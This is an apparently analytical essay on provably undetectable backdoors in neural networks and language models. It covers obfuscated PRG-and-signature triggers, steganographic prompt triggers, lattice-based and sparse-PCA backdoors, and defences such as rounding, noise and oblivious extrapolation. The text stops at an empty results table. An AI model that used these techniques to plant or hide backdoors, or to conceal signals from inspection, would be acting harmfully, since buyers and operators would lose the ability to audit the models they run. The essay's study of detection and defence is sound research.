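Suppose a toy generator with a two-bit seed and a four-bit output maps 00 to 0110, 01 to 1011, 10 to 0001 and 11 to 1100. If the circuit stores 1011, the seed 01 passes the check, whereas no seed passes for 0111. The generator can produce four of the 16 possible strings, so some seed satisfies the condition with probability 1/4 when the stored string is random.

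A generator with a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A randomly chosen string therefore makes the condition live with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The output is twice as long as the seed to keep this probability small. If the generator added only one bit, it could produce up to half of all strings, and the condition might be live half the time.

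Whenever r is unreachable, C_r and C behave identically. If they are also the same size, the definition of iO guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C_r) from iO(C) with more than a negligible advantage. This holds for every such pair of circuits, including the one whose r is easiest to detect, so it also holds on average over all unreachable r.

Adding up the three steps gives

|Pr[A(iO(C̃)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C)) = 1]| ≤ ε_PRG + 2^(−λ₁) + ε_iO,

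where ε_PRG is A's advantage against the PRG and ε_iO is its advantage against the obfuscator. The first and last terms depend on unproven assumptions. The middle one is pure counting and holds against a detector with unlimited computing power. Such a detector would still find the backdoor, because it could try all the seeds.

The published proof uses the same argument but has several notation errors. Most confusingly, its intermediate circuit compares PRG(x_PRG) with PRG(r) instead of r itself. A PRG output always has a seed, so some input would always satisfy a condition that is supposed to be unsatisfiable. The proof also draws r from strings of length λ₁ at one point instead of 2λ₁, and gives a probability as 1 − 2^λ₁ instead of 1 − 2^(−λ₁). In the main text, the planted circuit passes only x_C to the original program, while the clean circuit receives the whole input, so the two would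 differ on ordinary inputs whenever the spare bits affect the answer. Passing the whole input to C, as in the formula above, removes the difference. With these corrections the theorem holds, provided that the circuits have equal size.

The first two steps are also enough to prove, without obfuscation, that the backdoor is unelicitable. Suppose someone who could read y* and pk had an efficient method for finding an input that passes both checks. If y* were replaced with a random string, the method would almost always fail, because such an input would almost never exist. Its success or failure would therefore reveal whether the stored string came from the PRG. Obfuscation is needed to hide that the condition exists.

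### How much padding the clean circuit needs

iO makes no promise about circuits of different sizes, and the backdoored circuit is larger than the original. It contains all of C, together with the malicious program, the generator and the signature verifier:

|C̃| = |C| + |Ĉ| + |PRG| + |Verify| + a few gates for the comparison and the switch.

The honest trainer must therefore pad C to this size with gates that don't affect its output. Kalavasis and colleagues include the equal-size condition in their definition of iO, but they don't mention padding in their honest pipeline or their proof. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also omits this step from a similar proof, probably because cryptographers treat it as routine.

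Padding still matters for the meaning of the theorem. An obfuscator's output can grow with its input, so if honest trainers do not pad their circuits, a bank might detect a backdoor by counting gates. The agreed procedure therefore has to include padding, for example by fixing a public size limit and having the obfuscator pad every circuit up to it.

For classifiers, the honest circuit needs little padding. The malicious program is a constant, so the padding only has to match the generator and the verifier, whose sizes don't depend on the model's size. If those two took ten million gates and the model's circuit took a hundred billion, the honest circuit would need to grow by 0.01%.

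The attacker may not need the honest trainer's cooperation. The proof requires the two circuits to have the same size and behaviour, but C̃ doesn't have to contain a gate-by-gate copy of C. If the attacker can find a slightly smaller circuit that computes the same function as C, she can use the gates she saves for the backdoor and deliver a circuit of exactly the original size. A circuit produced by mechanically converting a neural network probably has enough redundant gates to make this possible.

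Language models are a harder case. For them, Kalavasis and colleagues drop the signature, but the malicious program is an entire second model. If it is as large as the first, the honest circuit must roughly double in size, and a bank might reasonably ask why an honest trainer would agree to that. An attacker could reduce this extra size by changing only some of the original model's weights. A single circuit could then compute both models, with the trigger determining which values the changed weights take. The extra size would depend on how many weights she changed.

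### Whether the signing key would show

Kalavasis and colleagues say that non-replicability also depends on obfuscation, because otherwise anyone who inspected the network could see the secret signing key. Their formula does not support this. The circuit contains the public key pk but not the signing key, so someone who read the unobfuscated circuit still couldn't sign a new application.

The remark would be correct if the circuit used a message authentication code instead of a signature. Such a code takes less computation, but the same secret key both creates and checks its tags, so the circuit would have to contain the key, and only obfuscation could protect it. With signatures, obfuscation hides the backdoor's existence, while the signature scheme alone stops people from using leaked triggers on other applications.

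Leaked triggers reveal the other half of the backdoor key, the seed s*, because every triggered application contains the same seed in the same place. A customer who knows where to look can copy it, but can't use it on another application without a signature on that application's main content.

The protection is slightly weaker for the application that leaked. The signature covers x_C but not the seed field, and a secure PRG may ignore one bit of its seed. If it does, a customer could flip that bit in his own triggered application and still activate the backdoor. This gains him nothing in practice, since his application was already certain of approval. But the formal definition of non-replicability excludes only exact copies of inputs that the attacker has supplied, so the altered application would count as a new trigger. Signing x_PRG together with x_C prevents this. It does not affect the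 proof of undetectability, which holds for any signature scheme, even an insecure one.

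## From circuits to neural networks and language models

The hiding proof is about Boolean circuits, but the bank ordered a neural network. Kalavasis and colleagues bridge the gap by converting in both directions. In their obfuscated pipeline, an honest trainer

1. trains a network by any method,
2. converts it into a Boolean circuit,
3. obfuscates the circuit, and
4. converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network and releases it.

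The attacker follows the same steps, except that she plants the PRG check and the signature check in the circuit before obfuscating it.

The backdoor remains undetectable after the obfuscated circuit is converted into a neural network. This requires no new proof because the conversion is public and efficient, so anyone who could tell the two finished networks apart could also tell the two obfuscated circuits apart by converting them first. It is less obvious that the finished network is still accurate, or that the trigger still works after two conversions.

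### From a network to a circuit

Suppose the network f takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of default. A circuit handles only bits, so the trainer writes each input in binary and keeps the first k digits after the point. For example, 0.7 is 0.10110011… in binary, and with k = 4 it becomes 0.1011, or 0.6875. The trainer then replaces each addition and multiplication with gates that carry it out on bits, as a compiler would. The output bits are the circuit's answer, written as a binary fraction.

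The error depends on how steep the network is. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any single input. Dropping all digits after the k-th changes each input by at most 2⁻ᵏ, so

|f(x) − f_C(x)| ≤ L/2ᵏ,

where f_C(x) is the circuit's answer. With L = 10 and k = 20, the error is at most 10/1,048,576, or about 0.00001. Every further digit halves the bound, so even a very steep network needs only a few more. A network with L = 10,000 reaches the same accuracy with ten extra digits.

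The bound applies to the predicted probability. If the bank turns the probability into a decision with a fixed cutoff, an applicant whose probability is within 0.00001 of the cutoff may get a different decision from the circuit than from the original network.

### The way back

Gates are easy to turn into network units. If a and b are bits, NOT a is 1 − a, a AND b is the smaller of the two, and a OR b is the larger. A ReLU unit returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is enough to compute both:

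min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The difficulty is in getting the bits. The first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and can't jump. Kalavasis and colleagues replace the jump with a steep ramp,

min(1, max(0, 2^ℓ · (x − 0.5))),

which climbs from 0 to 1 just above 0.5. They subtract the digit found this way and use another ramp for the next digit, and so on. For most inputs this gives the correct digits. But with ℓ = 10, the input 0.5005 has a first "digit" of 0.512. The gates were built for zeros and ones, and when they receive about half a bit the result can be meaningless. A steeper ramp makes the danger zone narrower, but there is always one just above each rounding boundary.

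The solution is to run the circuit on several shifted copies of the input and return the median answer. For an input with n coordinates, the network makes 2n + 1 copies and shifts each one up by slightly more than the last. The largest shift is half a cell, where a cell is the range of numbers that share their first k digits. The shifts are spaced so that each coordinate can put at most one copy into a danger zone, so at most n copies are spoiled and at least n + 1 are sound. For a loan form with 20 numbers, the network makes 41 copies, of which at least 21 are sound. Because most copies are sound, the median lies between the smallest and largest of their answers, whatever the spoiled copies return.

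A sound copy may still land in the next cell, where the circuit gives a slightly different answer, so the method needs a smooth circuit. If the circuit's outputs differ by at most ε whenever its inputs differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ, the finished network's output stays within 2ε of the circuit's. For a circuit made from a network with Lipschitz constant L, ε is at most 3L/2ᵏ. Together, the two conversions then change the output by at most 7L/2ᵏ, which is about 0.00007 in the example above.

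The backdoored circuit is not smooth. On a triggered application it returns the attacker's chosen value, but if a single digit of the signature changes, it returns the ordinary answer. The published proof mistakenly applies the bound for smooth circuits to this circuit. The trigger still works because the attacker writes numbers with exactly k digits, which lie at the very bottom of their cells. Every copy except the unshifted one then falls safely inside the same cell and contains the full trigger. The network gets the chosen value from at least 2n of its 2n + 1 copies, so the median is also the chosen value.

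The vote also stops outsiders from using the danger zones to activate the backdoor without forging a signature. The bank could feed the network inputs from these zones, so that the hidden checks receive fractions instead of bits, a case that the security of signatures does not cover. But the median always lies between two sound answers, so such an input can activate the backdoor only if at least one sound copy contains a genuine trigger. Anyone who found an input that did this could read the trigger off that copy, and would have forged a signature.

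### The theorem for classifiers

Theorem 4.2 of Kalavasis and colleagues puts these pieces together. Assume that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, and let f be a trained network with Lipschitz constant L. For any target output c and any ε > 0, there is a backdoor attack with four properties:

- Planting the backdoor takes time polynomial in n, the size of the circuit, the key lengths, log L and log(1/ε).
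- The backdoored network is white-box undetectable with respect to the honest obfuscated one.
- The backdoor is non-replicable.
- Every input x has a triggered version x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε on which the backdoored network's output is within ε of c.

The double bars with the ∞ sign stand for the largest change in any one coordinate.

The attacker can hide a trigger in the last bits of each input number because they barely affect a smooth model's output. She treats the first k′ bits as the content of the application and writes the seed and the signature into the remaining k − k′. This changes each number by less than 2^(−k′). If the salary field runs up to $1 million and k′ is 20, the salary changes by less than a dollar.

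The attacker can spread the trigger's bits over all the fields. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature come to 640 bits, or 32 for each of 20 numbers, so k has to be 52. Double precision, the usual format for decimal numbers, has 53 significant binary digits, which is just enough, but single precision has only 24. A bank that stores salaries in whole cents leaves fewer than seven binary digits below the dollar. The theorem treats inputs as real numbers with as many digits as the attacker needs, but in practice the bank chooses the format.

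Real-number inputs also bring back a harmless loophole in the definition of non-replicability, because a near-copy of a trigger counts as a new one. A customer with one triggered application can raise a number in it by a small fraction of a unit in the k-th digit and activate the backdoor again, although the circuit receives the same input as before. Treating inputs with the same first k digits as identical would close the loophole.

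### A trigger made of words

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. It produces a long answer one token at a time, running again on the extended text after each addition. Converting such a model into a circuit is simpler than converting a classifier. The trainer represents each token as a row of bits with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, so the input needs no rounding. The conversion therefore has no cell boundaries to avoid and does not depend on the Lipschitz constant.

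However, text has no low-order digits. Replacing "salary" with any other token is a visible change, and there is no such thing as changing it by one part in a million. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function. This is a pair of functions σ and σ⁻¹. The first writes a string of M bits into a prompt, and the second reads it out again, so that

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every prompt x and every string m.

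Their Definition 4.7 uses this to say what a backdoored language model is. A model f̃ is a backdoored version of f if there are another language model f̂, a steganographic function and a condition E such that, for every prompt t,

- f̃(t) ≈ f(t), if E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 0;
- f̃(t) ≈ f̂(t), if E(σ⁻¹(t)) = 1.

In the construction, E is the PRG check from the planted circuit. The program decodes every prompt and tests whether the generator maps the decoded string to the stored value y*. An ordinary prompt decodes to a meaningless string, so the test fails and the honest model answers.

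Theorem 4.9 assumes that one-way functions, efficient indistinguishability obfuscators and a steganographic function exist. Given an honest model f and a malicious model f̂, the attacker can then build in polynomial time a model f′ that is white-box undetectable with respect to the honestly obfuscated f. If the attacker writes the seed s* into any prompt t, the resulting prompt t′ = σ(t, s*) satisfies f′(t′) = f̂(t′).

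The released program therefore contains two complete language models, a decoder and a generator. This gives the attacker more control than the classifier backdoor, which can only force a fixed output. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a student who uses a backdoored assistant to alter academic records, and someone who manipulates ticket prices through an airline's chatbot. The attacker has to supply the malicious model herself, by any means she likes, and the theorem guarantees only that she can hide it.

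The definition covers a single run of the model, which produces one token. By the second run, the text contains the prompt and the first token of the answer. If the decoder read the whole text, this extra token could change the decoded string and return control to the honest model. The attacker can avoid this by having the decoder read only a fixed stretch, say the first 128 tokens. But the model processes only a limited number of the most recent tokens, so in a long conversation that stretch eventually drops out and the backdoor switches off.

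### How much text a secret needs

The 2024 work only illustrates a steganographic function, as constructing one was outside its scope. In the illustration, the two sides share a dictionary that lists a common typo for each word. A correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelt one for 1. Each word carries one bit, so a 128-bit seed needs a prompt of at least 128 words.

About half the bits of a random seed are ones, so around 64 of the 128 words would be misspelt, too many to pass for normal writing. The attacker can use fewer typos by spreading them over a longer prompt. There are more than 2¹²⁸ ways to choose 19 words to misspell in a prompt of 1,000 words, so 19 typos are enough to encode the seed. But a request for a cheap ticket would then be two pages long, and longer still because words like "a" have no believable misspelling. A much shorter seed would be unsafe, since a 40-bit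 seed has only about a trillion possible values.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) attributes the low capacity of methods that edit an existing text to the text's limited redundancy. Methods that generate the text from scratch can hide more. At each step, a language model produces many plausible next words, and the secret bits, rather than a random number generator, determine which one is used. The receiver runs the same model to recover the bits from the chosen words.

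The limit is then the entropy of the text, which measures in bits how unpredictable the choices are. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) derives this limit for schemes whose output has the same distribution as the model's ordinary text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports using around 100% of the available entropy.

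A small part of the entropy may be unusable, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways and the receiver may pick the wrong one. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) gives an example in which one step offers 5.62 bits, but a receiver that tracks only one way of splitting the text loses 0.44 of them if it must decode without error. At the remaining 5.18 bits per token, a 128-bit seed would fit into 25 tokens. A real prompt would have to be longer, since many words are almost entirely predictable from the preceding text and carry hardly any information.

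An attacker who writes her own prompts could use such a method instead of typos. The method does not quite match the definition, which requires σ to work on any prompt it is given. The decoder would also have to run a language model to read the bits, though it might be able to use the honest model inside the program.

### What the language-model theorem leaves open

The definition of a steganographic function does not require the altered prompt to resemble the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 2¹²⁸ sequences of nine tokens. A function can therefore meet the definition by replacing the whole prompt with nine random tokens that encode the secret, or by leaving most of the prompt unchanged and adding those tokens at the end.

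Read literally, the assumption that a steganographic function exists is therefore trivially true. A useful version would also require the function's output to pass for normal text, but neither the definition nor Theorem 4.9 includes this requirement. Kalavasis and colleagues describe the hidden signals as leaving the apparent meaning of the text unchanged, but they do not define this property or prove that it holds. They prove that nobody can detect the backdoor by examining the model, though a triggered prompt could still be obvious to anyone who reads it.

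They also leave non-replicability unresolved. Anyone who works out the encoding from one triggered prompt can write its seed into others. To prevent this, a signature would have to cover some part of the message that stays the same when the attacker writes the signature into it. For the typo scheme, the text with its spelling corrected is a natural candidate. The attacker could sign the corrected text and then write the seed and the signature into it as typos. Encoding 640 bits this way would take 640 words. One would still have to decide what counts as a new trigger when two prompts make the same request in different words.

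The proof applies to any model that a circuit can compute, whether it is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, or a spam filter written by hand. Even when the original model is a transformer, the attacker releases an obfuscated circuit with network units in place of gates. This circuit has no attention layers, so a bank that expected ordinary transformer weights would see the difference immediately. The backdoor is undetectable only because the honest trainer releases the same kind of circuit. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such honest models contrived.

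The conversion is efficient in the theoretical sense, but the circuits are very large. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,500 gates, and a circuit has no loops, so every multiplication needs its own gates. A model with seven billion weights that uses each weight once for every token of a 1,000-token prompt would need roughly 10¹⁶ gates, before obfuscation adds more.

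### Cleaning the input

Kalavasis and colleagues concede that their attacks are not difficult to defend against. The bank can add a little noise to every number in an application, which scrambles the low-order digits. The operator of a language model can have a second model correct the typos in each prompt.

For the loan classifier, plain rounding works better than noise. If the bank keeps only the first k′ digits of each number and sets the rest to zero, it removes the trigger. An honest network's answer changes by at most L/2^(k′), which with L = 10 and k′ = 20 is again about 0.00001. The attacker could hide a trigger in the erased digits because the model barely uses them, which is also why erasing them has so little effect on an honest network.

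The 2024 work replies that attacks and defences have always alternated in cryptography, and that modified attacks could get past these defences too, but it describes no such attack. Whether the reply is right depends on the kind of input and on what the bank knows about its data.

Noise can leave a short form with too little capacity for the attacker's trigger. Suppose the bank adds noise of up to 1% of the range to each number. To survive this, the values she uses must be at least 2% apart, which leaves about 50 values per number, or 5.6 bits. Even if she rewrites the whole application, its twenty numbers can then carry only 113 bits, fewer than the 128 needed for the seed alone. However, with L = 10, this much noise could change the predicted probability by up to 0.1. A typical image, by contrast, has some 150,000 colour values, so she can use many of them for each bit of the trigger.

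The same trade-off limits the averaging defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* does not test that defence, so its effect on a working implementation of the backdoor has not been measured.

The attacker can also choose her targets in advance. Defences based on noise assume that the model is correct on most inputs close to the one being checked. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. A dishonest supplier who wants a particular return accepted can make the model accept every return close to it. Adding noise to that return then doesn't change the model's answer, and the model's measured accuracy hardly drops because so few returns are affected.

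This supports the reply, but the main results of the same work show that the reply does not hold in general. If the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear, the bank can get a reliable answer for an application x without querying the model on x or anything near it. The bank draws two random points on a straight line with x, chosen so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input. It queries the model on both points and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer for x. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Because the model is accurate on typical inputs and the bank queries only typical inputs, the backdoor almost never affects the estimates.

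Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this removes any backdoor, including kinds not yet invented. The bank needs no labelled data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs n, whereas fitting a linear model from scratch requires examples in proportion to n.

The guarantee requires inputs to be spread uniformly over a known region, which real loan applications are not. Extending the line also magnifies errors. For a final error of at most δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 20 numbers (n = 20) and δ = 0.04, that means 0.0001. Similar results exist for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, but all of these are far simpler than what a language model computes.

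Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, point out that slight changes to a text destroy messages hidden by earlier methods, so even light editing would stop many triggers. But they built schemes whose messages survive paraphrasing. An attacker could use such a scheme in the language-model backdoor without changing the proof of undetectability, which holds for every decoder, but would probably have to write longer prompts. *STEAD* (2026) describes a method designed to withstand random replacement, insertion and deletion of tokens, and gives its capacity in bits per thousand tokens, whereas less robust methods hide several bits in a single token.

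If the attacker knows exactly how the operator will clean the prompts, and the cleaning is deterministic, she can design the decoder to read only features that the cleaning doesn't change. A spelling corrector, for instance, doesn't change word choice or order. A stricter procedure removes more of these choices, but users must still be able to ask for different things, and the attacker can hide bits in whatever they can still vary.

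However, the attacker must choose a decoder before she delivers the model, while the operator can choose the cleaning afterwards and change it at any time. In the history that Kalavasis and colleagues appeal to, each side can respond to the other's latest move, but here the attacker can respond only if the operator accepts a new version of the model from her. To keep the backdoor working, she would need an encoding that survives every kind of cleaning the operator might later adopt, and the 2024 work does not show that one exists.

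## Whether the honest model must be obfuscated too

The loan-classifier and language-model versions of the obfuscated backdoor are undetectable only if honest developers also obfuscate their models. Otherwise, the bank can treat obfuscation itself as a warning sign.

### The case for obfuscating

Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons why an honest consultancy would obfuscate its model. Someone with white-box access could reverse-engineer the model and copy the consultancy's methods. The weights can also reveal part of the training data, which for a lender would include customers' financial records.

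A consultancy that only wants to keep its weights private can run the model on its own server and answer queries, which is simpler than obfuscating it. But if a bank refuses to send loan applications to an outside server, the consultancy has to hand the model over. Obfuscation is attractive then because the bank could run the model without learning how it works.

However, iO protects training data less well than this suggests. Suppose the bank wants to know whether Mr Smith's record was in the training data. Training with and without it generally produces two models that answer some inputs differently, and iO hides only the differences between programs that behave identically, so it may not hide whether his record was used. It also doesn't stop the model's answers from revealing training records. iO protects the consultancy's methods better, because an obfuscated model reveals no more about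 its design than an obfuscated version of any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. But a competitor could still train a copy on the model's answers.

### What a buyer can do

Most people who share models share ordinary weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a trained model for others to download. Users often want to train these models further or compress them, and an obfuscated circuit would prevent both.

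How much this matters depends on how many honest suppliers obfuscate. Suppose 1,000 suppliers offer loan models and ten are dishonest. If all 1,000 obfuscate, each model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and no efficient inspection can improve on that estimate. If only ten of the 990 honest suppliers obfuscate, half of the obfuscated models contain backdoors. The bank still can't tell which ones, but it can refuse all twenty and choose among the other 980.

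A bank that accepts the need for secrecy could ask for an auditor both sides trust. The auditor would inspect the original network and then obfuscate it herself, using her own random numbers. The consultancy could still tamper with the network beforehand, but it would have to hide the backdoor in ordinary weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that honest models containing obfuscated circuits are contrived and less natural than those in their own construction. Kalavasis and colleagues reply in effect that some restriction is unavoidable, because a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable is unlikely to exist for every training procedure. For example, if a procedure involved no randomness, the bank could repeat it on the same data and compare the results. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues allows any training method and restricts only how the developer releases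 the model. It is therefore best read as a warning that if buyers ever come to accept obfuscated models as normal, they will give up inspection as a defence.

### The cost of obfuscation

That future is a long way off. Bogdanov and colleagues call the obfuscated constructions concretely inefficient, and Choudhary and colleagues call iO impractical. Neither paper gives a running time for obfuscating a neural network. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

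For language models, the circuits are too large even before obfuscation. The seven-billion-weight model needs roughly 10¹⁶ gates. A file describing them would list two inputs per gate, each a number of about 54 bits, and would take up about 140 petabytes. The original weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes. An ordinary circuit could be stored more compactly because it repeats the same multiplication unit, but an obfuscator would probably have to destroy that regularity.

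Running the circuit is just as hard. Hardware that evaluated 10¹⁵ gates per second would need ten seconds for each token. If the obfuscator replaced every gate with a million others, an illustrative figure, each token would take almost four months.

A loan classifier with 10,000 weights and 52-bit numbers needs around 160 million gates, about 60 million times fewer than the language model. If iO ever becomes practical, the attack will therefore become feasible for small classifiers long before it does for language models.

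Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that heuristic obfuscation might lead to practical versions sooner, and they ask whether cryptographic tools weaker than iO would be enough. But the proof of undetectability would not carry over to a heuristic, and such methods have a poor record. Attackers broke every entry in the 2021 contest.

### A secret vector in a random first layer

A backdoor hidden in ordinary weights would avoid the dispute about obfuscation. The Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022 does this for networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues do it for deep networks of the form F(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first layer and g stands for all the later ones. They impose three constraints:

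1. A is an m-by-n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it. Engineers use such matrices to shrink large inputs because they roughly preserve the distances between data points.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for some positive α and β. The ratio β/α is the distortion. This rules out ordinary ReLU units, which turn every negative number into zero, but allows leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead. It also means that no later layer can reduce the number of dimensions.
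3. Inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixel values 0 to 255. With arbitrary real numbers the backdoor would be worthless, because anyone can use linear algebra to find a vector that A sends exactly to zero.

The dishonest trainer starts with a secret vector z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1. She then chooses the rows of A so that A nearly cancels z. For each row, she can draw an ordinary Gaussian vector a and a tiny number b, and use the corrected row

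a′ = a − ((⟨a, z⟩ − b)/n) · z.

Since ⟨z, z⟩ = n, the corrected row satisfies ⟨a′, z⟩ = b. With n = 10,000, ⟨a, z⟩ is typically around 100 and the entries of a are around 1, so the correction changes each entry by only about 0.01. Each change is too small to notice, but together they cancel almost all of the row's component along z.

The rest of the training is honest. To activate the backdoor on an input x, the trainer adds z to it. Then

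A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive almost the same vector as before, and the network returns almost the same output.

### Why the secret vector is hard to notice and hard to find

Let N(A) be the number of ±1 vectors that A cancels as closely as the trainer requires. An honest Gaussian matrix typically cancels some vectors this closely too. Because the trainer picks z first and then a matrix that cancels it, a matrix that cancels twice as many vectors is twice as likely to result. The density of her matrices is therefore the honest Gaussian density multiplied by N(A)/E[N], where E[N] is the average of N(A) over honest matrices.

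If N(A) were the same for every matrix, the tampered matrices would have exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) is rarely far from its average. For a tolerance on the order of √n · 2^(−n/m) per row, the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² exceeds 1 by at most about m/n, up to a logarithmic factor and a term that shrinks exponentially in m. By standard inequalities, this limits every detector's advantage without any cryptographic assumption.

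The proof that outsiders can't use the backdoor requires cryptography. Suppose an outsider finds two inputs x₁ and x₂ with nearly equal outputs. The later layers don't shrink distances much, so Ax₁ and Ax₂ are also nearly equal. This means A maps x₁ − x₂, a vector of small integers, to nearly zero. An efficient method for finding such vectors would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

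Theorem 7 of Bogdanov and colleagues combines the two arguments. Strength is again the outsider's smallest output difference divided by the key holder's, and D is the distortion. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

- the distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is at most √(m/n), and
- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D).

The distance is the largest advantage that any detector can have. If n = 10,000, m = 400 and D = 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the strength is 2²⁵/2,000, or nearly 17,000, but the distance is √0.04 = 0.2. A detector that reached this limit would classify a model correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An advantage of 0.2 is large enough to count as a failure in cryptography.

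The test that sums the squared first-layer weights performs below this limit. In the example, the sum averages 4,000,000 for honest models and 3,999,600 for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 2,800, so the test's advantage on a single model is only about 0.06. But if one supplier backdoored 400 models, their average sum would be nearly three standard errors below the honest average. A trainer who tampers with every model she sells therefore risks discovery, which would not be true if the advantage were negligible.

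Stronger compression improves both figures. With m = 100, the strength rises to about 10²⁷ and the distance falls to 0.1, but the network then has only 100 numbers per input to work with instead of 400. The distance falls slowly, and the trainer would have to compress each input to a single number to bring it down to 0.01.

A distortion of 1 is also a generous assumption. In the detailed version of the theorem, the guaranteed strength is multiplied at every layer by the slope of the leaky ReLU, for which 0.01 is a common default. Two layers reduce the 17,000 to 1.7, and a third reduces it to 0.017, where the theorem no longer guarantees the key holder any advantage. With m = 100, the guarantee would hold for up to thirteen layers, provided their weight matrices add no distortion.

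### The clothing experiment and the search for collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. An ordinary classifier would have violated their constraints because its last layer has to compress its input into ten scores. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

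To activate the backdoor, they added a scaled-up z to an image of an ankle boot. The altered image's embedding was much closer to the original's than that of another, randomly chosen ankle boot. They first had to make all images greyer to keep the changed pixels within the allowed range, and this reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

The experiment shows that such a network can learn a useful task and that the backdoor works, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size. The first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256. If we ignore the constants and assume no distortion, the formulas give a strength of about 0.02 and a distance of about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance for future work.

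They also tested how well an outsider could find a vector that A nearly cancels, using a single layer with n = 100. With m = 10, multiplying A by the planted vector gave a vector of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search methods was 0.03. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, finds the planted vector if the trainer makes the cancellation too exact. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed when the cancellation was less exact, and they expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger problems.

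These planted vectors cancel far more exactly than the theorem allows. An honest matrix would almost certainly have no vector that cancels so exactly, so a detector with unlimited time could expose the tampering by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient detector could expose it, but leave the question open. In a matrix with m = 30, a standard statistical test showed nothing unusual in any row.

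Since training never changes the first layer, the bank can easily guard against this backdoor by generating that layer itself or requiring the trainer to derive it from a public seed.

### What the key holder gains

The secret vector z gives its holder much less control than the obfuscated backdoor does. The holder can use it to find distant inputs that produce almost the same output, but cannot choose what that output is. The network also contains no second program that could override its normal output. In a system that compares images, the holder could make an altered image pass as a match for the original. A rejected loan applicant would gain nothing from adding z to his application, because the altered application would receive almost the same score and be rejected too.

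Another reason the construction does not apply to language models is that z changes every coordinate of the input. Bogdanov and colleagues mention text as an example of naturally discrete data, but if each token is encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1, adding z produces an input that no longer represents text. The constraints also exclude ordinary language models because their first layer is trained.

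### Sparse secrets in trained classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues start from image classifiers that someone has already trained in the usual way. In such a network, an encoder turns the image into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder alone and has three steps:

1. The attacker searches for a faint pattern, at most 24 steps out of 255 per pixel, that pushes the encoder's output in a secret direction when added to an image.
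2. In each hidden fully connected layer, she alters some of the weights so that the layer passes the signal on in a new secret direction.
3. In the last layer, she gives the strongest positive response to the class she wants.

Let w be the list of weights leading into one of the altered units. The attacker replaces it with

w + η + ξs,

where s is the secret direction, ξ is a random number with variance σ², and η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate. Only ξs carries the signal. The noise is there to mask it, and the honest model in the theorem has weights w + η.

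Telling the two apart is then a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Given t random vectors with d coordinates each, the solver must decide whether they vary equally in all directions or vary more along one unknown direction with only k non-zero coordinates. Specialists believe this is hard if k is at most about √d and θ/k is far below √(log d / t), where θ = σ²/τ². The evidence comes from planted clique, the problem of deciding whether a random network contains a hidden group of nodes that are all linked to one another.

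The resulting guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one, because a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow but may not shrink fast enough to be negligible.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects, SVHN house numbers and GTSRB traffic signs. They then trained the fully connected layers further on a small clean sample, in 20 passes, to see whether this removed the backdoor. The average results, in per cent, were:

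| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Trigger success | Trigger success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
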